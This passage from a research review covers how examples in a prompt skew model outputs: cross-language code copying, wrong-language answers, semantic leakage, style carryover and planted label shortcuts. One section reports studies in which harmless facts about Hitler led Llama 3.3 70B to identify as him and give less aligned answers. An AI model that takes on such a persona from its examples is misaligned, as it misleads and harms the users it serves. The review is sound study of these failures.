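| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | 40 | 0 | 32 |
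| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 35 | 40 | 1 | 30 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 40 | 40 | 0 | 18 |
| RWKV-7 13B | 35 | 40 | 35 | 40 |

When the example was visible, all four models nearly always copied it exactly. When given only the record, the three transformers wrote the function in their own way and made more mistakes. RWKV-7 copied the example in both cases, probably because it keeps everything it has read in one running memory, so inserting that memory also brought in the example's text.

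Copying was a good response in this test, since the example was the answer. The test shows that a model can hold a version of a program that works in several languages and still copy the text in its prompt, though it doesn't show that these models would copy Java when asked for Python. A model that gives a Java fix for a Python bug may therefore have been able to write the fix in Python but copied the example anyway, in which case a better prompt could solve the problem.

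The separation between languages is also incomplete. The researchers gave Gemma a Java task and inserted a record of the "loop" strategy that came from Haskell, a language in which programmers rarely write ordinary loops. The result was valid Java, but it used a chain of stream operations, as a Haskell programmer might. Directly requesting a loop in Java produced a different program. A Java example could similarly affect Python code. For instance, the model might suggest a class with `get_city()` and `set_city()` methods where most Python programmers would use a plain attribute. This fix would parse and pass most tests, so pass@1 would not detect the skew.

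### Judging code instead of writing it

A reviewer reads code in one language and writes mostly English. Its main task is to decide what is wrong with the code, and the language of the example could influence that decision even if no Java appears in the answer. The experiments on writing code can't detect this because they only test whether a program works.

The closest match to the Java case is a short study by Liu, Suwanachote and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Cross-Language Transfer for Refactoring Detection with Large Language Models*. *Refactoring* means reorganising code without changing what it does, for example by renaming a method or splitting it in two. The models had to detect refactorings in Python code when given Java examples, Python examples or no examples. The researchers scored each model by F1, which is high only if the model finds most of the refactorings and raises few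 false alarms.

| Examples in the prompt | Average F1 on Python |
|---|---|
| None | 0.430 |
| Java | 0.501 |
| Python | 0.506 |

The Java examples brought over 90% of the benefit of the Python ones. This is good news for the team with the Java example, and no other experiment here compares all three prompts on a judging task. However, refactorings are much the same in both languages, so a Java example of a renamed method also shows the model what to look for in Python. Bugs differ more between the two languages. For example, a Python function can have a default list that separate calls share, and a Java example about a null reference is a poor guide to that bug because Java has no such fault.

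The other experiment by Baltaji and colleagues gives some idea of how much the type of judgement matters. They trained CodeT5, a model with 220 million parameters, to judge code in one language and tested it on others. These are the average F1 scores:

| Task | Trained on the same language | Trained on another language | No training on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the kind of algorithm a program uses | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
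| Decide whether a program compiles | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Decide whether two programs do the same thing | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.49 |

Training on the wrong language lowered scores only slightly when the task was to name the algorithm, which doesn't depend on the language, and more when it was to predict whether a program would compile, which depends on each language's rules. Comparing two programs fits this pattern less well, because the loss was just as large even though what a program does doesn't depend on its language either. The scores in the last column are so low mainly because the model had never learned the tasks, so they don't show how a modern chat model would do without examples. The training also differs from a single example in a prompt, because it used tens of thousands of programs and changed the model's weights.

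Wu and colleagues also included a judging task, in which a model had to say whether a program solved a given problem. They argue that transfer between languages matters more in practice for judging than for writing. A developer training a model to write Ruby can take any problem, ask for Ruby and run the tests. Training it to judge Ruby requires existing Ruby programs, which may be scarce. Examples for a prompt can be scarce in the same way. A team with years of Java reviews and almost no Rust reviews will probably use a Java example when prompting for reviews in either language.

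No known study isolates the effect of a single example in a code-review prompt on a current model. Liu, Suwanachote and colleagues come closest, but an average F1 score would not reveal the failure in the Java case. Suppose a Java example leads a reviewer to raise ten more warnings about missing values in Python code, five of them correct, and to miss five shared lists it would otherwise have caught. It would find as many real bugs as before, so its score would fall only because of the five false alarms, and the score would not show that the example was responsible. On the present evidence, a Java example probably reduces a strong model's overall accuracy on Python only slightly, but nobody has measured whether it changes which bugs the model finds.

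## When the example and the query are in different natural languages

A single example can make a model answer in the wrong language. In a 2024 experiment, a model answered English questions entirely in English 99.5% of the time, but only 5.5% of the time when the prompt contained an example in another language. However, an example also made the model better at following requests to answer in a specific language.

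### The Language Confusion Benchmark

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko et al., 2024) introduced the Language Confusion Benchmark, which uses 7,100 prompts to test whether models answer in the right language. It covers 15 languages. A *monolingual* prompt is written in the language expected for the answer but doesn't specify that language, such as a question in Chinese about how to clean chopsticks. A *cross-lingual* prompt is written in English and explicitly requests an answer in another language, such as an essay in Korean.

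The models write up to 100 tokens per prompt, and a program called fastText identifies the language of each line, ignoring lines of four words or fewer. The main measure is the *line-level pass rate*:

$$\text{LPR} = \frac{\text{number of responses with every line in the right language}}{\text{total number of responses}}$$

An otherwise Arabic answer fails if it contains even one line of English. The measure does not test whether the answer is correct, so a fluent but nonsensical Arabic answer would pass.

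Without examples, Llama 3 70B Instruct passed only 46.0% of the monolingual prompts, mainly because it tended to reply in English. The base version passed 94.8%, which suggests that instruction tuning on mostly English data caused this tendency. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the successor, passed 99.0%. Cross-lingual prompts were harder for most models. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, passed 92.4% of them, and Llama 3.1 passed 81.4%.

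### One example, two opposite effects

Marchisio and colleagues then added examples to prompts for Command R, a model with 35 billion parameters from the company Cohere, and for its base version. They translated a few English questions and answers by machine, and never used an example in the language that the answer should be in. For instance, a cross-lingual prompt might show an English question about cheese that asks for a reply in French, then a French answer, then a new question that asks for a reply in Arabic. These are the pass rates:

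| Model and prompt | Monolingual | Cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|
| Command R Base, plain prompt | 86.2 | 1.1 |
| Command R Base, question-and-answer layout | 85.3 | 20.9 |
| Same layout, one example | 94.1 | 90.7 |
| Same layout, five examples | 99.0 | 95.0 |
| Command R, no example | 98.6 | 68.1 |
| Command R, one example | 68.3 | 82.9 |

The base model had often translated an instruction instead of answering it, and the examples showed it that it should answer. Five examples nearly removed its confusion on monolingual prompts. French was an exception with one example, as its score fell from 85.3% without examples to 47.5%, but it rose to 98.3% with five.

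Command R could already answer questions, and the example made it do much worse on monolingual prompts, though the drop varied widely between languages. Scores fell by fewer than 10 points in seven of the 15 languages, but they fell from 100% to 23.7% in Hindi, from 98.5% to 17.0% in Chinese and from 99.5% to 5.5% in English. Some of this variation may come from the examples, which must have been in different languages for different queries, because any single language would have matched the queries in one of the 15.

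The English result is hard to explain without the example. Models fall back on English more often than on any other language, so a default would have pushed the answers towards English. An error by the program that identified the languages is also unlikely, because it judged nearly all of Command R's answers to be in English when there was no example. Prompt length is an unlikely cause too, since one question and answer added little to it. The cross-lingual failures, by contrast, come from the model's defaults, because Command R failed almost a third of those prompts without any example. Adding the example made these failures less common.

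The first explanation, that the model infers too narrow a task, can account for both effects. An example with a German question and a German answer fits both "answer in the language of the question" and "answer in German", and an English query doesn't rule out the second task. An example with an English question that asks for French and a French answer is much less ambiguous, because it fits "answer in the language requested" but not "answer in the language of the question". It still fits "answer in French", but a query that asks for Arabic makes that task very unlikely.

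Command R improved on cross-lingual prompts in all 14 languages tested. Simple copying would have made it worse on these prompts as well as on monolingual ones, because the example's answer was always in the wrong language for the query. The examples stated the language in a separate instruction, but the pass rate also rose, from 69.0% to 80.6%, on queries that named the language within the task, as in "write an essay in Korean". The model had therefore learned more than the wording of the instruction. Copying could still explain the monolingual result if the example usually has less influence than an explicit request for a language, but often has more influence than an implicit one.

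Neither explanation easily accounts for the difference between the two models. Si and colleagues found that a base model was more likely than an instruction-tuned one to follow an incidental feature of the examples, but here the examples hurt the instruction-tuned model more. The layout may be responsible, because Command R Base received the example as text, while Command R received it as an earlier exchange in a conversation. Someone who has just asked a question in German might well want the next answer in German too. Marchisio and colleagues say only that Command R had difficulty with examples in other languages. Their pass rates also don't show whether the failed answers were entirely in fluent German, as the narrow-task explanation would predict, or a mixture containing phrases from the example.

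### Where in an answer the switch begins

The *confusion point* is where the first token in the wrong language appears in an answer, and it can come anywhere. In examples from Marchisio and colleagues, Llama 3 answered a Japanese question about rowing machines in English from the first word. Mixtral, a model from Mistral, began explaining the uses of oil in Chinese and switched to German mid-sentence. Command R wrote a Korean answer with a stray "would".

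Switches tend to happen where the model has several likely options for the next token. Marchisio and colleagues looked at 15 Chinese answers from Command R and found nine points where the language switched. At those points, the software was choosing at random among 3.6 likely tokens on average, compared with 1.6 elsewhere. In one case, it picked the English word "called", which was only the third most likely token, with a 22% chance of selection. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely, therefore increased the number of stray English words. Nine points are too few for precise figures, but the pattern suggests that an example needs only a small influence at such a point to change the language of an answer.

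For a follow-up experiment in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) tested Llama 3 8B on the monolingual prompts, and it passed only 36.5% of them. They found the confusion point in each failed answer and replaced that one token with the token chosen by a multilingually tuned version of the model. This raised the pass rate to 68.9%, preventing about half of the failures. Italian improved from 34% to 86%, but Turkish only from 33% to 50%.

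This fits the copying explanation. Once an answer contains an English word, more English becomes likely, while a word in the right language makes English less likely.

Nie and colleagues also examined which tokens the model favoured at each layer. In the early and middle layers, the highest-ranked tokens were mostly English, even when the answer came out correctly in Arabic or Chinese. In correct answers, the right language overtook English in the last few layers, but at confusion points English stayed ahead.

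So Llama 3 8B answered in English because it failed to move away from English at the last step. The same failure can't explain why Command R answered English questions in another language, since Command R left English when it should have stayed in it. Nie and colleagues put no examples in their prompts, so their results don't show whether an example acts on the same layers.

### Examples in English, in one language or in several

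The benchmark measures only the language of an answer. *Blessing of Multilinguality* (Tu, Xue and Shi, 2025) tests how the examples' language affects accuracy. Tu, Xue and Shi gave eight models six examples each, in English, in one other major language, in a random mixture of major languages, or in the language of the query. The models solved school maths problems, chose the more likely cause or effect of an event, or decided whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. The first two tests exist in parallel translations, so the examples could keep the same content while their language changed.

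The table gives accuracy on the maths problems, averaged over Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. Models are trained on relatively little text in these languages.

| Model | English examples | Chinese examples | Mixed examples | Examples in the query's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2 | 63.0 | 60.2 | 62.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1 | 63.4 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | 43.7 | 44.7 | 47.5 | 55.4 |
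| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.4 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 60.3 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 57.0 | 64.6 | 63.3 | 65.8 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 29.4 | 31.7 | 30.1 | 32.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.2 | 43.9 | 51.0 | 54.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.8 | 86.6 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| Average | 55.1 | 57.2 | 57.8 | 60.6 |

Across all three tests, mixed examples beat English ones in 18 of 24 comparisons on such languages, and examples in the query's language beat mixed ones in 22. In one problem, a worker earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for five hours of overtime. When the question was in Thai, a model given English examples calculated the overtime pay as $48 and answered $448. Given mixed examples, it correctly answered $460.

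The benefit varied a lot between models. Llama 3 8B did best with English examples. GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model in the table, did about equally well with all four kinds, perhaps because stronger models have less to gain. It did improve a little on the cause-and-effect test, where its average in the lower-resource languages rose from 81.7% with English examples to 83.1% with mixed ones and 86.0% with matching ones.

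Some of the largest gains on that test are misleading. Each question offers two choices, so guessing would get about half right. Yet after English examples, Llama 3 8B scored 10.2% in Haitian Creole and 7.6% in Quechua, and Aya Expanse scored zero in Quechua. As with Mistral 7B on the Ukrainian news texts, many of these answers were probably in a form that the scoring program didn't accept. With mixed examples, Llama 3 8B rose to 51.8% and 46.4%, still no better than guessing.

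### Why a mixture can help when none of it matches

In the Bayesian account, examples in German, Chinese and Spanish make it less likely that the task is limited to one language, much as a single Python example did among several in Java. A Thai query then fits the same pattern, because the language already varies between the examples.

This can't be the whole reason, because sentences unrelated to the task helped too. Tu and colleagues kept the examples in English and put a sentence from Wikipedia before each one. Sentences in French, Japanese or Chinese gave better results than English sentences in about four-fifths of the comparisons, although fewer than half of those gains were statistically significant. The non-English sentences may have prepared the model to process other languages. Full examples in several languages usually helped more than these sentences did.

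Tu and colleagues looked for signs of this inside two of the models by comparing which *neurons*, the individual units of the network, were most active under each kind of prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, the most active neurons with mixed examples overlapped by 79% with those for examples in the query's language. The overlap was 62% for English examples and 61% for Chinese ones. But the Chinese examples gave better accuracy on the maths problems than the English ones, so the overlap is a poor guide to how well a set of examples will work.

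A mixture also reduces the risk of choosing a language that doesn't suit the model. Japanese examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's average on the maths problems to 68.1%, the best result apart from matching examples, but Qwen2 7B did slightly worse with them than with English ones. A team can't easily predict such differences, and a mixture tends to give a result between those of the individual languages.

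### Changing the language inside the model

Translating an example may change more than its language, because a translation can be clumsy or take up more tokens. Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, a paper from February 2026, left the English examples as they were and changed how the model represented them. They ran the same questions and answers through a model in English and in another language, averaged the hidden states at one layer over all the tokens, and subtracted the English average from the other. For $N$ pairs of texts, this gives a *language vector*:

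$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( h_i^{\text{other}} - h_i^{\text{English}} \right)$$

When the model later processes English examples before, say, a Swahili question, the software replaces the hidden state $h$ of each token in the examples with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The examples stay in English, but the model's internal representation of them moves towards Swahili. Kirtane and Huang also tried adding the vector to the question, the whole prompt or only the last token of the examples, but adding it to all the example tokens worked best on average.

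They tested three models on two sets of maths problems and on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. These are the average scores for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Test | English examples | Mixed examples | English examples with steering | Examples in the query's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (maths) | 61.0 | 63.2 | 65.9 | 68.2 |
| MSVAMP (maths) | 65.8 | 68.7 | 68.6 | 70.1 |
| XNLI | 61.4 | 61.7 | 64.3 | 65.0 |

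Steering closed more than half of the accuracy gap between English and matching examples on all three tests. The prompt's wording and length stayed the same, so neither can explain the gain. This is fairly good evidence that the language of the examples itself lowers these models' accuracy by a few points.

The exact size of the effect is less certain. The steered scores use the layer, strength and position that worked best for each language on a separate set of questions. When all the languages shared one setting, the gain on MGSM fell from 4.9 points to 2.0. A random vector, tuned in the same way for each language, also raised the score by 1.4 points, so part of the improvement is unrelated to language. Each language had only 84 test questions on MGSM, so each question was worth 1.2 points, but the average gain remained when Kirtane and Huang repeated the experiment with different examples.

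Steering also requires text in both languages and access to the model's hidden states, which companies that sell the use of a model usually don't provide. A team without that access could first ask the model to translate the English examples into the query's language. On MGSM, this scored 66.1%, about the same as steering, but the model had to write an average of 324 extra tokens per question.

### Right answers in the wrong language

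These accuracy gains don't show that the model answered in the language of the question. In the maths experiments, both Tu and colleagues and Kirtane and Huang kept the worked reasoning in English, because earlier research had found that models solve problems better that way. An example "in the query's language" therefore paired a Thai question with English reasoning and a number. Both papers scored only the final number, so an English explanation given to a Thai pupil could count as correct, although the Language Confusion Benchmark would fail it for being in the wrong language.

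With English examples, Llama 3 8B solved 76.9% of the maths problems in seven major languages, including English. It kept to the right language only 36.5% of the time on Nie and colleagues' monolingual prompts, which had no examples. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but they show that a high accuracy score is little evidence that a model answers in the right language.

Getting a model to respond in the right language can also slightly lower its accuracy. Nie and colleagues switched off 100 neurons that seemed to contribute to confusion points in Llama 3 8B. The share of lines in the right language rose from 36% to 78%, but accuracy on XNLI fell from 46.4% to 44.9%. According to Kirtane and Huang, earlier attempts to steer models towards the right output language also tended to lower accuracy.

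The same trade-off could arise in a single example. An example that answers a Thai question with English reasoning may help the model solve the next problem, but may also teach it to explain the solution in English. Thai reasoning would be a better model for answers meant for a Thai reader, but it might reduce accuracy. Neither maths experiment included examples of that kind, so they don't show how much accuracy would fall.

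## When the example carries a tone, a style or a persona

A program can identify the language of an answer, but tone is harder to check. Suppose a shop wants short replies to customers, so it gives a model one sample, "Refund issued. Allow five days". Another customer then writes that the flowers for a funeral never arrived, and the model answers, "Flowers lost. Refund issued." The reply is short, as the shop wanted, but it is also cold, which the shop didn't want. If the model would have apologised without the sample, then the sample skewed the tone of its reply.

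This case is invented, and no experiment reproduces it exactly. Researchers have mostly studied its parts separately, such as irrelevant details that affect an answer, replies that match the length of earlier text, and examples that suggest a persona.

### Semantic leakage

When GPT-4o was asked to complete "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", it wrote "eucalyptus leaves", which koalas eat but people don't. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named this effect semantic leakage and measured how common it is.

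They wrote 109 prompts that each contained an irrelevant detail, and paired each one with a control prompt that left it out, such as "His favorite food is". A program then judged which of the two answers was closer in meaning to the detail, here "koalas". The *leak rate* is the percentage of pairs in which the answer to the prompt with the detail was closer, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{leak rate} = 100 \times \frac{\text{pairs where that answer was closer} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{ties}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

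If the detail has no effect, either answer is equally likely to be closer, so the leak rate should be 50%.

All 13 models scored well above that. With BERTScore, one of three similarity measures in the paper, the leak rates of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were between 70.8% and 76.9%. These are the rates for the ten Llama models:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8 | 72.6 |
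| Llama 2 13B | 70.4 | 71.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 71.9 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.6 | 76.3 |

If the detail always pulled the answer closer in some cases and did nothing in the rest, a leak rate of 78.1% would mean that it affected about 56% of the answers, not 78.1%. The rate also depends heavily on the similarity measure. GPT-4 scored 61.2% with one and 84.4% with another. Gonen and colleagues also chose details with strong associations, so ordinary prompts may leak less. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the existence of leakage than for its size.

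Some leakage could come from a reasonable guess about intent, since a writer who mentions koalas just before asking about food may have a reason for it. That explanation doesn't fit leakage from idioms. In one prompt, a woman "got cold feet" when it was her turn to speak, and stayed at home the next day because of an injury. The prompt stopped just before naming what she had hurt, and GPT-4o supplied "ankle". The literal meaning of "feet" has nothing to do with the story, so an association between words is a better explanation than a guess about what the writer wanted. Copying exact text doesn't explain it either, since the prompt never mentions an ankle.

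### Whether larger models leak less

*Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) tested four instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the same 109 prompts and on 720 new ones about colours. On the colour prompts, the BERTScore leak rate rose from 60.7% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 77.4% for the 3-billion model, then fell to 73.4% for the 7-billion model. The smallest models may have leaked less because the context had less effect on their answers in general. After a sentence about a freshly painted house, the smallest model wrote that a woman saw a tree in the yard, whether the house was black, green, brown or orange.

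The 3-billion-parameter model scored highest mainly because it repeated words from the prompt. For instance, it put tangerine orange candles on a cake with tangerine orange icing. Smilga points out that the leak rate also counts repetition that makes sense, such as a woman seeing "a green house" after somebody paints it green.

In *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting the Teardrops?*, Kopru, Mashal and colleagues (2025) studied *expression leakage*, in which a model uses emotionally charged language that is unrelated to the context. Larger models within a family did this less. Negative sentiment in the prompt caused more leakage than positive sentiment, and changing the prompt didn't solve the problem. If the effect of sentiment carries over to worked examples, an irritable sample reply would cause more leakage than a cheerful one.

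The two results don't necessarily conflict. A very small model may not have learned enough associations to leak them, while a much larger one may be better at distinguishing the relevant parts of a prompt from the irrelevant ones. Smilga tested no models above 7 billion parameters, and the Llama models show no clear trend beyond that size. Among the instruction-tuned models, the largest Llama 2 leaked more than the smallest, but the largest Llama 3 leaked less than the smallest.

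Newer models are still sensitive to irrelevant context. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Private information in the context left statistical traces in answers to unrelated requests, even though the models refused to reveal it directly. More capable models tended to leak more. However, Fairoze and colleagues link these traces to models avoiding a value they were instructed to protect, whereas semantic leakage pulls an answer towards a detail in the prompt. A sample reply normally comes with no such instruction, so this result is only weak evidence that a strong model would pick up the sample's tone.

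None of these four papers tested worked examples. "He likes koalas" is part of the passage the model has to continue, while a sample reply is a separate, labelled text. The label might help the model ignore the sample's subject. But the model is also meant to imitate the sample, which could strengthen the sample's influence. We therefore can't use the leak rates to predict how often the shop's replies would turn cold.

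### Length, wording and variety

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, measured style more directly. They gave 16 Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models the start of a conversation and had them write one speaker's remaining lines. The conversations came from everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews. The researchers compared each new line with the one before it. If the two lines have $a$ and $b$ words, their similarity in length is

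$$1 - \frac{|a - b|}{a + b}$$

A ten-word reply to a 30-word line scores 0.5, and a reply of equal length scores 1.

People also adapt to each other in conversation, so Blevins and colleagues calculated the same scores for the lines that the models had replaced. In 30 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, the models matched the previous line's length significantly more closely than the original speakers had, and in 38 they reused significantly more of its words. This comparison helps to separate ordinary adaptation from excessive copying. It is less useful for the film scripts, whose lines came from screenwriters and showed little adaptation.

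Instruction-tuned models generally matched length and wording less than base models did, but they repeated more names from the previous line. Gonen and colleagues likewise found that the meaning of a detail in the prompt influenced instruction-tuned models' answers more than base models' answers. Instruction tuning may therefore make models carry over less of a text's style but more of its content, though the two papers used very different tests.

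Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a single worked example most directly, in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. In December 2025 they had 12 models list creative uses for a plastic bottle, 100 times for each of ten prompts. One prompt included an example, storing yarn in the bottle so that it doesn't tangle. Another assigned the model a persona, "the most creative person on the planet".

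| Prompt | Average originality (1 to 5) | Average number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3.49 | 57.6 |
| One example | 3.48 | 49.5 |
| Creative persona | 3.89 | 20.5 |

The example hardly affected originality, but 11 of the 12 models produced fewer ideas. Gemma 3 27B, for example, went from 31.2 ideas to 21.8. Nobody asked for a shorter list, so this looks like skew. The average drop is less reliable, because more than 60% of it comes from GPT-5.1 and Qwen 3 235B, whose lists varied greatly in length between attempts. The example also seems to have replaced the plain request's opening words, "Think of all kinds of things", so some of the drop may come from losing that encouragement.

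An average originality score can't show whether the ideas moved towards the example. If the yarn example led a model to suggest more ways of storing things, the ideas could still be as original as before. The persona changed both measures far more than the example did, so briefly describing the desired character may influence creative writing more than giving a sample of the writing.

Examples may also reduce variety. *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Training Example Generators*, a 2023 paper on recognising fallacies, used models to write new training texts. When the prompt contained two or five examples, the new texts tended to resemble one of them closely and repeat its form. The similarity scores partly reflect the scoring method, which compared each new text with every example and kept the highest score. That score will usually be higher with five examples than with one. But the researchers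 also saw the repetition when they read the texts.

*Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2024) reports that prompts without examples produced the least varied texts, because the prompt was the same every time. Prompts with examples also led to repetition. Both papers can be right if an example narrows what a model writes in response to one prompt, but changing the example from prompt to prompt makes the whole collection more varied. A shop that keeps one sample reply in a stored prompt would get narrower replies, with no change of example to vary them.

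*In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) reports that models can learn from examples to associate a text's length with its label. If all the long complaints in a prompt are labelled "urgent", the model may treat length as a sign of urgency. This finding is about classification and doesn't show that a short example produces short replies. The paper also mentions earlier work on *copy bias*, where a model copies the wording of examples instead of learning the task from them.

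None of these experiments measures how often a current model reuses a sample reply's stock phrase where it doesn't fit, or whether one curt sample makes the model curt with an upset customer.

### Harmless facts about Hitler

Examples can also suggest who is speaking. Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested this in a February 2026 post, *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B questions and answers about topics like birthplace, daily habits and favourite music. Each pair fitted Adolf Hitler's life, but on its own was harmless and did not identify him. They then asked the model five questions about its identity, such as its name and its mother's name, and five unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

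After about six pairs, the model identified as Hitler half the time, and after 15 it almost always did. The post reports that this rise fits the S-shaped curve of Bigelow and colleagues' belief-dynamics formula. The model's average *alignment score*, a rating from 0 to 100 of how acceptable its answers to the unrelated questions were, fell from about 92 to 53, and to between 20 and 30 with 32 pairs. None of the pairs expressed a political or moral view, so the model must have supplied Hitler's views from its training. It could do this by inferring a persona from the examples, but not by copying their text.

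GPT-4.1 also came to identify as Hitler about 90% of the time, but its alignment score stayed between 70 and 80. It was less resistant to the Terminator, the film character who is a killer in 1984 and a protector in 1995. When the prompt indicated 1984, GPT-4.1 responded as the killer about 44% of the time after one example and over 70% after more. Llama reached only about 30% with 32 examples. A model that resists one persona may still adopt another.

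Sets of facts about German cities, Israeli dishes and birds had essentially no effect, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues think the examples must point to a persona the model learned well in training. A famous person's life explains all the facts at once, whereas a list of dishes doesn't suggest anyone in particular.

A follow-up by other researchers, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), largely supports the idea that fame matters. It used the same method with 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie. On average, Llama 3.3 70B adopted the persona's identity 0.3% of the time after four pairs, 10% after six and 50% after 32. The more famous figures reached 80 to 100%, while obscure ones stayed at zero. Some of the zeros may have another cause, because five personas were general types, such as a Renaissance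 advisor, with no well-known name or birthplace for the model to give.

Fame may not be the whole explanation. Sturgeon and colleagues note that earlier researchers made a model behave like someone from the 19th century by *training* it on old-fashioned bird names. The model must already have had some persona that fitted those names, yet the names had no effect when Berczi and colleagues put them in a prompt. Examples in a prompt may be weaker evidence than training.

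The size of the drop in alignment is also uncertain. Berczi and colleagues collected 100 answers for each number of pairs, but they did so by asking the same five questions 20 times each. Several of those questions, such as one about whom to invite to a dinner party, make it easy to express a persona. On a broader set of 38 questions, the alignment score fell only from about 91 to 74. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, rated all the answers. It could probably recognise whether an answer gave Hitler's name, but scoring alignment from 0 to 100 leaves much more room for error.

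### Whether the model was playing along

A reader who tried to repeat the experiment, with all the pairs in a single message, found that Llama often guessed what was going on. After 15 pairs, it wrote that the user seemed to be compiling a profile of someone, and it answered a question about gender roles by describing the views of that person's era. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same behaviour, and that models adopt personas from examples largely as role-play.

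Evidence from inside the model supports this. Sturgeon and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that use a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. When Llama took on a persona from examples, it asserted outdated beliefs, but the probes showed little change in which statements it represented as true. A longer prompt can't explain that small change, because neutral facts and facts shuffled between personas didn't produce it. The probes may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds instead of whether the model represents it as true.

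If a model plays a role because it wrongly infers that the user wants one, the result is still skew. For example, a history teacher might include ten answers in Darwin's voice to show the right reading level, then ask for a modern explanation of heredity. An answer that stayed true to Darwin's persona would leave out DNA, so it would not give the teacher the explanation they asked for.

The risk is probably lower for ordinary prompts than in these experiments. Every answer in the experiments is a first-person statement about the speaker's life, whereas a sample reply about a refund contains much less information about who is speaking. Most of the personas also appeared only after more than the three to five examples that Anthropic recommends.

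### When the user wants the style

Many people include writing samples in a prompt so that the model will imitate them. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested how well this works for ordinary writers. They gave six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, five texts by the same author and a summary of a sixth, and asked for a new text in the author's style. Because the summary determined the content, they could judge the style separately, using programs that identify authors, measures of vocabulary and sentence structure, and an AI-text detector.

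The models partly succeeded with news articles and emails, but did poorly with blogs and forum posts, where style is more personal. Their writing often returned to a generic tone, and adding more samples helped little. A single example can still skew an answer, perhaps because obvious features like length are easier to pick up than the habits that make one person's writing recognisable. The shop's model could then copy the brevity of the sample reply without sounding like the employee who wrote it.

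A few samples often don't show which of their features belong to the style. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026), which used three abstracts per scientist, points out that authors write in their own style about their own topics. A model may therefore copy the topic instead of the style. If all three abstracts are about batteries, a new one that mentions batteries may seem closer to the author's style than it is.

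A study can avoid this problem by stating in advance which features the model should follow. For example, a prompt in *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026) instructs the model to use the examples for style, grammar and fluency, but not to reuse their main entities, events or meaning. An output that repeats an event from the examples is therefore skewed, while one that only borrows their sentence structure has followed the instructions.

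The shop could make the same distinction by writing two sample replies of equal length, one cold and one with an apology, and giving the model the same complaints with each. If the model's replies are equally short but the cold sample leads to fewer apologies, its tone has carried over. Replies without a sample would show how often the model apologises by default. The result would count as skew only because this shop wants apologies, since a shop that had deliberately chosen a blunt style would be getting the replies it asked for.

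## When the query lacks what the examples share

The examples in a prompt sometimes share a feature that the query lacks, as when a Java example is paired with a Python query, a German example with an English query, or a curt sample reply with a message from an upset customer. This does no harm if the model ignores the feature. If the model doesn't ignore it, accuracy can fall below the zero-shot score, which is the score with no examples at all.

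Much of the research on this problem uses *natural language inference*, the kind of task in MultiNLI and XNLI. "The actor encouraged the lawyer" does not follow from "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer", although the two share nearly all their words. But in most collections of sentence pairs, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually does follow, so a model could often be right by using word overlap as a shortcut. If every example in a prompt fits this shortcut, the examples don't show whether the prompt's author wants the model to compare meanings or words. The ambiguous prompts that Si and colleagues wrote had the same problem, since sentiment and subject explained the labels equally well.

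A model that relies on word overlap could have learned to do so in training rather than from the prompt. Researchers can rule this out by inventing a shortcut that appears only in the examples.

### Planted shortcuts

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, gave models prompts with labelled examples and asked them to classify reviews as positive or negative. They added the meaningless sentence "This is a shortcut." to examples with one of the two labels, then added it to new reviews whose correct label was the other one. The models often gave these reviews the label that the sentence had accompanied in the examples.

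These are the results for OPT, a family of open models, with four examples in the prompt. The changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy on film reviews, no shortcut | Change with a planted word | Change with a planted sentence | Change on product reviews, planted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 90.1 | −5.8 | −21.8 | −49.8 |
| OPT 2.7B | 86.1 | −0.8 | −27.4 | −58.6 |
| OPT 6.7B | 93.5 | −8.5 | −23.6 | −49.2 |
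| OPT 13B | 96.0 | −20.6 | −33.7 | −34.6 |

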